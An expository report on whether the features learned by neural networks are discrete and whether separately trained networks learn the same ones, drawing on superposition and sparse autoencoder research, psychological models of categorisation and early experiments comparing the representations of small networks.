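# Are the features that neural networks learn discrete, and do separately trained networks learn the same ones?

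## What a feature is, and what discreteness and recurrence would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in layers, and each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to compute a list of numbers from the list before it. Training starts with random weights and changes them gradually until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies what the lists in the middle should contain, but researchers find that they reflect recognisable properties of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle, a dog's head or a place name. These properties are the network's features.

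This report asks whether features are discrete items that one could list and count or positions in a continuous space, and whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same ones. If features are not discrete, no catalogue of them can be complete. If they recur across networks, findings about one network will carry over to others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) goes further and suggests that studying networks may amount to studying the data that shaped them.

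### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. We can't draw that space, but distances and angles in it are defined the same way as in two dimensions.

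The simplest way for a network to represent a feature is with a single neuron. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a neuron for the word "blue" would need to have a large value when the word is "blue" and a value close to zero otherwise, and changing that value by hand would need to push the output towards or away from blue things. The last condition matters because a neuron can correlate with blue even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

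A feature can also lie along a direction, a line through activation space that may cut across many axes. A famous example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction for gender, though no single neuron has to represent it. Multiplying the activation by the direction entry by entry and adding the products measures how strongly a feature is present. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the result is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

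The definition of a feature is less settled than the examples suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third. That definition is awkward here because it settles both of this report's questions in advance, by requiring a feature to have its own neuron and to recur across sufficiently large networks. This report defines a feature as a property of the input that some network represents. This leaves open whether the network represents it with a neuron, a direction or a curved region, and whether any other network represents it the same way.

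### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". It also reports an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to write short explanations for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons.

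One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network. It compressed five features x into two numbers, h = Wx, and was trained to rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

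Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on its neighbours at cos 72° ≈ 0.31. A negative b followed by the ReLU can cut these small false readings to zero, and they seldom add up as long as features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

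Superposition is an established fact in the toy network, because the experimenters chose the features, but it is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to pull them apart. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list, z = ReLU(Eh + c), in which almost every number is zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

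‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds λ to the loss for every unit of activity, which keeps most of the z's at zero. Designers usually hold the columns of D at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking all the z's and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the z's any sparser.

A latent is one entry of this dictionary. It has a row of E that determines when it fires, a strength zᵢ, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A latent is part of the SAE, and researchers hope it corresponds to a feature of the network. They guess which feature it stands for by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that an SAE recovered features they had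 planted in artificial data almost exactly. Their first try on a real language model was inconclusive. Later SAEs found millions of interpretable latents, but many of the latents in one SAE can be missing from another that differs only in its seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

### Four meanings of "discrete"

A feature may be discrete in the sense that it is either on or off. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they define a feature as a function on a subset of the inputs and call it active only on that subset. A feature for the value of whole numbers, for example, is active on "7" and "12" and inactive on "cat". A feature that is discrete in this sense can still vary continuously in strength when it is active. The planted features in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues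 were exactly zero most of the time and otherwise took any value between 0 and 1.

"Discrete" can also mean that the network has a countable list of features. This is hard to test because an SAE's latents may not match the network's features one to one. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. It has six features, but a large SAE might learn nine latents, one for every coloured shape. The loss above makes this likely. Suppose red is the direction (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), so that a red circle gives (1, 1). Rebuilding it from two latents takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity, while a single "red circle" latent along the diagonal takes only about 1.41.

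Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, encounter the same problem with order. A sum of the features for "2", "1" and "7" cannot distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. One could use a separate feature for each pairing of number and position, which makes 120 features for their lists of six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20. They instead used multiplication to combine 20 item vectors with 6 position vectors. When they replaced the hidden states of small trained networks with the results, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. Multiplication thus let 26 vectors replace 120, so the number of features one counts depends on how one allows them to combine.

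At the other extreme, the list may be far longer than what anyone has found so far. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 13 million features, some of them for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The Claude model could also answer questions about small coffee shops there, and Chris Olah, who led the work, took this to suggest that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. The DeepMind researcher's essay disputes this inference because a network may be able to use a fact without storing a separate entry for it, much as a chess program can choose the better move without any single number encoding the reason.

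A third meaning is clustering, where activations gather in clumps with empty space between them. Whether activations are clustered depends on where the empty space lies, as *The World Inside Neural Networks* by Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curved string. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the predicted car moved smoothly. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the image often became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. The string had large voids around it but no gaps along its length.

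Finally, a feature may be discrete in the sense that it is one-dimensional, a single strength along a single direction, rather than a manifold (a curve or curved surface). Engels and colleagues give a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is a bundle of simpler ones. Latitude and longitude could split into two features if the two numbers vary independently, and dog breeds could split because no two of them occur at once. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either way. The standard example is a circle. Even then, the contrast between one-dimensional features and manifolds is less sharp than it looks. Anthropic describes a manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. It proposes continuity as the mark of a real manifold, so "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

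A feature can be discrete in one of these senses and not in another. For example, seven separate clumps can sit on one circle, which makes the feature both clustered and two-dimensional. An SAE's output doesn't settle whether a feature is discrete, because it is a list of latents whatever the shape of the underlying feature. Goodfire found a curve that arranged words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", which the SAE had split into 23 latents with labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', none of which mentioned rhyme.

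### Why weights cannot be compared directly

Subtracting one network's weights from another's doesn't show whether the two learned the same features, because the same neurons can appear in a different order. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the table of weights changes but every output stays the same. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and random initialization determines which one a network ends up with.

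A search for matching pairs undoes a reordering. Rotation is harder to deal with. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible transformation M to a word embedding and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read it, and the network behaves exactly as before. Suppose that network A has one neuron for "red" and one for "round", and that network B holds the same points turned by 45 degrees:

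| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine (red) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Pea (round) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Tomato (red and round) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Over these inputs, B's first neuron has a correlation of 0.87 with "red" and −0.87 with "round". Its second has a correlation of 0.50 with both. Neither neuron in B is a copy of either neuron in A, and the two ways of pairing them differ only in the sign of one correlation. But the distances between inputs are the same in both networks: the fire engine and the pea are 1.41 apart, and each is 1 away from the tomato. No information is lost either, since adding B's two numbers and dividing by 1.41 gives the exact value of "red".

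B's second neuron is also polysemantic, since it responds to red things and to round things. But two features can fit in two dimensions without superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition.

This freedom exists only where nothing acts on the neurons one at a time, as in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it would turn the pea's −0.71 into 0 and halve its distance from the fire engine. In layers with a ReLU, the axes are special, and it makes more sense to look for features in single neurons.

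### Five levels at which a feature can recur

Recurrence, which the literature calls universality, therefore depends on what one compares. The strictest comparison checks whether a single neuron in one network has values that rise and fall with those of a single neuron in the other over many inputs, which does not happen in the example.

Comparing directions works better, because even though "red" lies along the first axis in A and along the diagonal in B, a rotation maps one onto the other. Researchers first have to find that rotation, usually by fitting it to matched activations. A flexible enough fit will align almost anything, so they need to check it on new inputs.

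Different sets of directions can span the same subspace, or flat region. For example, two dictionaries for the same network might have different latents for colour that span the same plane, with one using red–green and blue–yellow axes and the other using axes halfway between.

One can also ignore directions and compare only how close together the inputs lie in each network. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, contrast this with the search for matching neurons. Comparing distances needs no fitted rotation, and the example passes this test perfectly. But one cannot tell from three matching distances that the features were "red" and "round".

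The last level is the algorithm. Two networks may follow the same steps but store the intermediate results quite differently. Barez and colleagues call this weak universality, and use strong universality to mean that the representations themselves converge. They find the weak form better supported.

If every neuron in a layer has an exact partner, the distances must agree, but the tomato example shows that the distances can agree even when some neurons have no exact partner.

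### Null baselines

Three inputs are too few to distinguish a real match from chance. Randomly assigning B's three activations to the fire engine, the pea and the tomato gives the same correlation of 0.87 one time in three. Even if B's feature were an exact copy of "red", a third of the shuffles would still give a perfect correlation.

The null baseline is the score that unrelated networks would get by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". To build one, they randomly change which inputs one network's activations are matched to, leave the other network's activations as they are, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times. The real score must be higher than nearly all of the shuffled scores to count as above chance.

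The baseline depends on the measure. One common measure takes the k nearest neighbours of each input in both networks and counts the overlap. With n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), so ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs give 1%. For measures built from all the pairwise products of activations, the chance level grows with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs, so wide networks look more alike than narrow ones even when they share nothing. Choosing the best-matching layers also inflates the score, because two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs, and the best of 576 chance results will be well above a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the choice of the best pair inside every shuffle.

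Beating a shuffled baseline shows only that two networks are related in some way. Two networks that merely passed the pixels along would beat it, but we wouldn't say they had learned the same features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used stricter controls. Its measure of how widely models share a dimension averaged 0.196 for trained models, against 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for components computed directly from the pixels. The comparison with the pixel components shows that trained models share more than the strongest patterns in the images. Untrained networks, which control for what the architecture supplies before any learning, also differed significantly from the trained ones.

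## Prototype, exemplar and cluster models of concept formation

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people learn a category by storing one summary of it, every example, or something in between. Most of their models treat an item as a point in a space with one axis per property, such as size or colour. A neural network's activations are also points in a space, so each model can also serve as a hypothesis about how a trained network arranges them.

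### Prototypes and exemplars

A prototype model stores one point per category, usually the average of its members. The similarity between a new item x and category A falls with the distance d between x and the average p:

s(x, A) = exp(−c · d(x, p))

The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls. Under a common rule, the probability of answering "A" is the similarity to category A divided by the sum of the similarities to all categories.

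To test what people store, Posner and Keele (1968) made up a few patterns of dots and shifted the dots at random to produce distorted versions. Participants learned to sort the distortions but never saw the originals. Afterwards, they sorted the originals about as accurately as the distortions they had practised on, and more accurately than new distortions. One would expect this result if they had averaged the distortions they practised on.

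In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch argued that membership in a category comes in degrees. Her participants largely agreed when they rated how good an example of its category each item was. Rosch and Mervis (1975) also asked people to list each item's attributes, and found that the highest-rated items shared the most attributes with the rest of their category. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) list other effects from this literature: people are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, recall typical items more often, and more readily extend a new fact about a typical item to the whole category.

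But these findings don't prove that people store averages. An exemplar model stores every labelled example and no summary at all. In Medin and Schaffer's version (1978), one compares a new item with a stored one property by property and multiplies by a number below 1 for each mismatch. If that number is 0.3, two mismatches give a similarity of 0.09. Nosofsky (1986) extended this to continuous properties and added up the similarities to all the stored members xᵢ of a category:

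S(x, A) = Σᵢ exp(−c · d(x, xᵢ))

Here d is a weighted sum of the differences on each property, and the weights represent how much attention the learner pays to each property. An original dot pattern lies in the middle of its distortions, so it is fairly similar to all of them and its summed similarity is high. Typical birds have high summed similarity for the same reason. The exemplar model therefore explains both results without a prototype.

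Categories with more than one centre are a better test. *SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2004) gives the example of spoons, which tend to be either large and wooden or small and steel. The average spoon is medium-sized and half wooden, but hardly any real spoons are like that.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) tested how people learn categories like this. Participants sorted eight figures, which differed in shape, size and colour, into two groups of four, and were told after each answer whether it was right. In Type II, one of six versions of the task, one group might contain the dark triangles and the light squares, and the other the light triangles and the dark squares. Both groups are then half dark, half triangular and half large, so they have the same average and a prototype model can only guess. Yet people learned Type II faster than Type IV, which a prototype model can learn.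 An exemplar model can learn Type II by giving size a weight of zero.

### Clusters that a learner adds as it goes

Cluster models store more than one point per category but fewer than one per example. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes prototype, exemplar and cluster models as ways of estimating how likely each category is to produce a given item. A prototype model fits a single bell curve to the category, an exemplar model puts a small bump on every example, and a cluster model adds up several curves.

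The main problem for a cluster model is how many clusters to use. Anderson's rational model (1991) uses probabilities to set this number. After n items, the prior probability that the next item belongs to an existing cluster with m members is gm/((1 − g) + gn), and the prior probability that it starts a new cluster is (1 − g)/((1 − g) + gn), where g is a constant between 0 and 1. With g = 0.5 and ten items seen, a cluster of six has a prior of 55% and a new cluster has a prior of 9%. The model multiplies each prior by how likely that cluster is to produce the item, so an item that fits none of the existing clusters will usually start its own.

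SUSTAIN, the model of Love and colleagues, adds a cluster when it makes a mistake. It begins with one cluster, centred on the first item. For each later item, it computes the activation of every cluster j:

Hⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢʳ exp(−λᵢ μᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ λᵢʳ

In this formula, μᵢⱼ is the distance between the item and the cluster on property i, λᵢ is the attention given to that property, and r controls how much attention matters. The cluster with the highest activation predicts the category. If the prediction is right, the cluster's centre moves a little towards the item. If it is wrong, SUSTAIN creates a new cluster centred on the item. For example, a bat is small and has wings, so the nearest cluster might be one for small birds. When the label shows that the bat is a mammal, SUSTAIN creates a cluster for it, and later bats will join that cluster. When there are no labels, SUSTAIN adds a cluster whenever the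 highest activation is below a threshold.

On the six tasks of Shepard and colleagues, SUSTAIN most often used two clusters for Type I, four for Type II, six for Types III to V and eight for Type VI. This matches the order of difficulty for people. But the exemplar model ALCOVE also reproduces that order, so these tasks don't show which model is right.

Better evidence for clusters comes from an experiment by Medin, Dewey and Murphy (1983) with photographs of nine women. Participants learned either nine first names, one per face, or two surnames shared among the faces. The first names took 7.1 rounds of practice on average and the surnames 9.7, even though there were more first names to learn. ALCOVE, an exemplar model, stores the same nine faces in both conditions and could not reproduce the advantage for first names. SUSTAIN reproduced it (7.2 and 9.7 rounds), because very different faces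 that share a cluster activate it only weakly. To get this fit, however, Love and colleagues had to add a property unique to each face and let the fitting procedure choose its weight.

### One new item, three answers

The following example shows how far apart the models can be. A learner has seen seven items, each with two measurements:

| Category | Training items |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 5), (9, 5) |
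| B | (5, 7), (4, 6), (6, 6) |
| C | (5, 0), (5, 4) |

The new item is (5, 5). Let the distance between two points be the sum of their differences on the two measurements, and let similarity halve with each unit of distance. The cluster model is a simplified SUSTAIN that uses plain distance instead of the activation formula and places each cluster at the average of its members. Suppose the items arrive in the order (1, 5), (5, 7), (9, 5), (5, 0), (4, 6), (6, 6), (5, 4). The three B items end up in one cluster at (5, 6.33). Each of the other four items gets its own cluster because it either comes first or leads to a wrong prediction.

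| Model | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (similarity to the average) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.13 | A |
| Exemplar (summed similarity) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.53 | B |
| Cluster (similarity to the nearest cluster) | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C |

The prototype model assigns the item at (5, 5) to A because the average of A is exactly that point, though both members of A are four units away. The exemplar model assigns it to B because B has three members two units away, and together they outweigh the single C item one unit away. The cluster model assigns it to C because it uses only the nearest cluster, however few items that cluster contains.

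The prototype model also gets one of the training items wrong, since (5, 4) is closer to the average of A than to the average of C. The other two models classify all seven training items correctly. So two learners can classify every training item the same way and still disagree about a new one, because they stored different things.

### Categories without stored points

A neural network stores what it learns in weights, which training changes a little at a time, and need not store averages, examples or clusters. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, trained a small network on facts about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it had to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". At several points in training, they recorded the activations of an eight-neuron layer for each item. After 50 passes through the facts,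 all eight items had nearly the same activations. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, and after 150 the network also distinguished trees from flowers and birds from fish.

The network learns the broad division first because of how the weight changes add up. While all the animals have similar activations, any change that helps the network learn that a canary can move also helps with the salmon. A change that helps it learn that a canary can fly makes it wrong about the salmon, and training on the salmon reverses that change. The order of learning depends on which properties occur together rather than how common each one is. The network learned that the canary has wings before it learned that it is yellow, even though three of the eight items were yellow and only two had wings. Wings occurred together with feathers and flying, whereas the yellow items were a bird, a fish and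 a flower.

Saxe and colleagues turned this explanation into exact mathematics for a simpler kind of network, with two layers of weights and no ReLU. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of items and their properties into a sum of distinctions. Each distinction has a strength s, a position for every item and a weight for every property. For canary, salmon, oak and rose, one distinction has the two animals on one side and the two plants on the other, with a large weight for "can move". Weaker distinctions separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If the network's weights start out small, the time it takes to learn a distinction is approximately

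t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where ε is how strongly the network represents the distinction at the start and τ sets the unit of time. With ε = 0.001, a distinction of strength 2 takes 3.8τ and one of strength 1 takes 6.9τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), which gives 7.6τ and 6.9τ, so the broad distinction has no head start.

Some distinctions are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in random data, in which K objects tend to share L properties out of a total of N objects and M properties. The network picks it up only if

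C = SNR · KL/√(NM)

is greater than 1, where SNR measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 objects that share 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26, so the network learns it. With 30 objects and 30 properties, C is about 0.71 and the network misses it. Gradual changes to the weights can therefore produce a fairly sharp boundary between the categories a network has and those it lacks.

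In this account, the network still learns something like a prototype in its weights, but it describes a contrast between two categories rather than the centre of one. In the mathematics of Saxe and colleagues, an item's position on the bird–fish distinction measures how typical it is, with typical birds at one end, typical fish at the other and a rose near the middle. The property weights for that distinction are an average of all the items' properties, weighted by those positions.

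A similar order appears in language models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that words close together in a tree of categories, such as "bird" and "animal", also tend to occur near each other in text. They proved that if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the tree, the strongest directions in word embeddings separate broad categories and weaker ones separate finer categories. They found this pattern in the older embedding method word2vec and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. In their example, the bird–fish and flower–tree distinctions are equally strong in theory, so any rotation of the two directions within their plane works equally well, and two networks could share the plane without sharing either direction.

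### Whether the clusters are in the world

If the structure of a category comes from the data, different learners should find the same categories. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an informal version of this argument in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). He imagines a space with an axis for every measurable property, so that each object is a single point. Robins, sparrows and pigeons would form tight clusters close together, with penguins and ostriches further out. On this view, the clusters existed first, and people formed the category "bird" by observing them. This also explains why a definition such as "feathered flying things" can point to the right cluster even though penguins don't fly.

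The natural abstraction hypothesis, as John Wentworth states it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has two parts. The first is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people ordinarily use. Wentworth also expects these concepts to be roughly discrete, with no two arbitrarily close together, because otherwise a child could not work out what a word means from a few examples. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this work, distinguishes the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. Finding the same features in two networks would support the hypothesis but would not show that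 the description is correct.

One weakness of the argument is that clusters depend on how one measures distance. Yudkowsky's map of birds uses similarity as people perceive it, so it already depends partly on the observer. In SUSTAIN, attention stretches some axes and shrinks others, so two learners who attend to different properties will see different clusters in the same items.

The order of the items also matters. In the seven-item example, suppose the two C items come first. The cluster model starts with (5, 0), correctly predicts C for (5, 4), and merges the two into one cluster at (5, 2). If the rest arrive in their earlier order, the other clusters are the same as before. But the nearest cluster to (5, 5) now belongs to B, so the model's answer changes from C to B. Both sets of clusters sort all seven training items correctly, so more practice wouldn't remove the difference.

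The full SUSTAIN model behaves the same way. It usually solved Type IV with six clusters, but occasionally the order of the examples allowed it to use only two. Love and colleagues also gave it a set of unlabeled cartoon animals to divide into two groups. It nearly always sorted them by a single property, such as head shape, and which property it used depended on the order in which they appeared. Gureckis and Love (2002) found the same order effect in people.

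Different tasks can also produce different clusters from the same items. In experiments by Yamauchi and Markman (1998), some participants predicted an item's category from its properties, and others were told the category and predicted a missing property. When SUSTAIN simulated the two tasks with the same eight items, it typically formed six clusters for predicting categories and two, one per category, for predicting properties.

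How much of this applies to neural networks is less clear. SUSTAIN can create a whole cluster in response to one item, whereas a network is usually trained on the same data many times and changes only slightly each time. Saxe and colleagues assume steps so small that the network in effect responds to the average over all the items, so their order hardly matters. The designer's choices still matter, though. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits without labels. The standard design encourages the compressed images to form a single cloud, while a variant encourages them to gather around 20 or 500 learned prototypes. The variant separated the ten digits much more clearly. Since there were no labels, the groups must have been present in the data, but how distinct they became depended on the designer's assumptions.

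### What each account predicts about networks

If networks form prototypes, the activations for each category should cluster around one average, with space between the averages of different categories. The order of the items doesn't affect a prototype model, so the distances between averages should also be the same across networks trained on the same data. The philosopher Paul Churchland described small networks in terms of prototypes, and in some image classifiers the last-layer activations for each class do cluster around their mean.

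If networks work more like exemplar models, their behaviour should depend on how close a new input is to particular training items, and they may form no clusters beyond those already in the data. Two networks trained on different photographs of dogs could then label new photographs alike without sharing any stored examples, so agreement between their outputs would not be evidence of shared features.

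A cluster model predicts several clumps per category. Two networks should agree about widely separated clumps and disagree about items that fall between them, like (5, 5) in the example. If networks learn as SUSTAIN does, changing the order of the training data should sometimes change the number of clumps.

Saxe and colleagues' theory makes the most precise prediction about recurrence. In their networks, the learned distinctions determine the activations up to an arbitrary rotation, which depends on the random starting weights. As in the tomato example, individual neurons therefore differ between networks, but the similarities between items are the same. This holds only if each network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, and small starting weights bring it close to that. When Saxe and colleagues started two networks with large random weights, the networks gave the same outputs,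 but the similarities between items' activations differed. Their proof covers only networks without a ReLU or any other nonlinearity.

In their theory, whether the learned distinctions are discrete depends on the data. If the items fall into separate groups, the distinctions pick out those groups. If the items are arranged in a ring, so that each one shares most properties with its neighbours, the distinctions are smooth waves around the ring.

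## Small networks trained on one sorting task: an early test of shared concepts

Saxe and colleagues predicted that networks trained on the same data can differ neuron by neuron but still have the same similarities between items. Two researchers had tested a version of this idea twenty years earlier, in response to an argument between philosophers.

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, and that concepts close together are similar in meaning. One of his examples was a network that learned to name the people in photographs and to tell male faces from female ones. According to *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), the activations in the hidden layer (the layer between input and output) fell into separate regions for faces and other scenes, and the face region divided into male and female parts. Churchland took the average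 of each part as its prototype. A point midway between the two prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that defining concepts by their positions in a space does not establish whether two people share a concept. Two concepts can occupy the same position only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes mean the same things. But networks can have different numbers of neurons, and even when the numbers are equal, the neurons need not correspond. Matching the axes would already require a test for sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to provide.

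### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks represent a set of items in the same way if the distances between the items are the same in both, so comparing the networks doesn't require matching their axes.

Suppose that network P has two hidden neurons and network Q has three, and that we show both of them three colour samples:

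| Sample | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Crimson | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) |
| Blue | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) |

We first measure the distance between every pair of samples within each network. For scarlet and blue in P, the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

| Pair | Distance in P | Distance in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet–crimson | 0.20 | 0.30 |
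| Crimson–blue | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Scarlet–blue | 1.00 | 1.28 |

We then compute the correlation between the two columns of distances, which is above 0.999. We never compare a neuron in P with a neuron in Q, so it doesn't matter how many each network has. Rotations don't affect the correlation, as in the tomato example, and neither do differences in overall scale.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure. If Q had scarlet and crimson the wrong way round, the correlation would still be 0.94, because most of it comes from the large gap between the two reds and the blue.

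### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three of the encodings used readings of each sample's light at 12 wavelengths. The "real" encoding gave the readings as decimals, the "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, and the "gaussian" encoding replaced each reading with five numbers that showed how close it was to five reference values. The "sequential" encoding contained only the three digits of the sample's number, from 001 to 627.

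They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden neurons and different random starting weights. The correlations between distances were all above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding. The correlations were all above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones.

The figure of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because these three encodings were already similar. Distances between the raw inputs had a correlation of almost 1 for real and gaussian, and about 0.6 for binary and either of the others. The sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated with the rest, but they revealed much of the answer because the samples were numbered in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows.

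In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks was 0.934 for both the real and sequential encodings. The hidden layers' correlation with the input distances averaged only 0.23 and 0.33, respectively, so they were not just copying the inputs. Networks of different sizes therefore learned much the same similarity structure when they shared an encoding.

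The similarity between networks mostly did not hold across input encodings. The correlation between networks using the real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. But the correlation would also be low if networks resembled each other mainly because they received the same inputs. A low correlation between a network's representations and its inputs doesn't rule this out, because two networks can distort the same inputs in the same way.

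Townsend later repeated the experiments and obtained similar results.

### How much of the match comes from the labels

All the networks learned the same five labels, and this alone could produce a high correlation between them. If two networks each collapsed every colour to a single point, with the five points equally far apart, every distance would be either zero or one fixed value, and the correlation between the networks would be exactly 1. But neither network would contain any information about whether purple is more like blue or yellow.

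In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) found that training on labels moves a network's representations of inputs in the same category closer together and those of inputs in different categories further apart. Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden layers with the inputs, but they had no baseline for the effect of the labels. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* obtained such a baseline by training networks to reproduce their inputs and measuring the distances between hidden activations before teaching any categories.

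Townsend's own experiments show that a high correlation between networks doesn't always mean they arrange what they learn in the same way. He trained networks with 5 to 25 hidden neurons to identify people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15. When he compared the distances between activations for all pairs of photographs, the average correlation between networks was 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. He then averaged the activations for each person and compared only the distances between these averages. The correlation fell to 0.07 in both sets. The networks grouped each person's photographs together but arranged the people in almost unrelated ways, and they still identified most new photographs correctly. In networks with 80 hidden neurons, the correlation for the averages was above 0.8, so those networks did arrange the people similarly.

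However, the labels can't explain everything in the colour experiments. If they did, the real and sequential networks in the second experiment, which learned the same five labels, should have had a correlation far above 0.3.

### Clusters as the carriers of content

If networks can arrange the same groups differently, perhaps they share the groups rather than the arrangement. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argued that clusters of activations, rather than single neurons, carry content in a network. To find a cluster's content, one looks at the correctly classified training samples that fall into it. The cluster represents the property that these samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task.

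Shea's main argument is that clusters explain how a network can handle new inputs. A new input produces a new list of numbers, but if that list falls in an existing cluster, the later layers process it much as they do the training samples there. The network's answer will usually be right if the new input shares the property that brought those samples together. If the input lacks that property, the network has misrepresented it, and a theory of content needs to allow for such mistakes.

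The property does not have to be one the trainers chose. NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to turn written letters into speech sounds. Its hidden activations separated vowels from consonants, though none of its outputs stood for "vowel".

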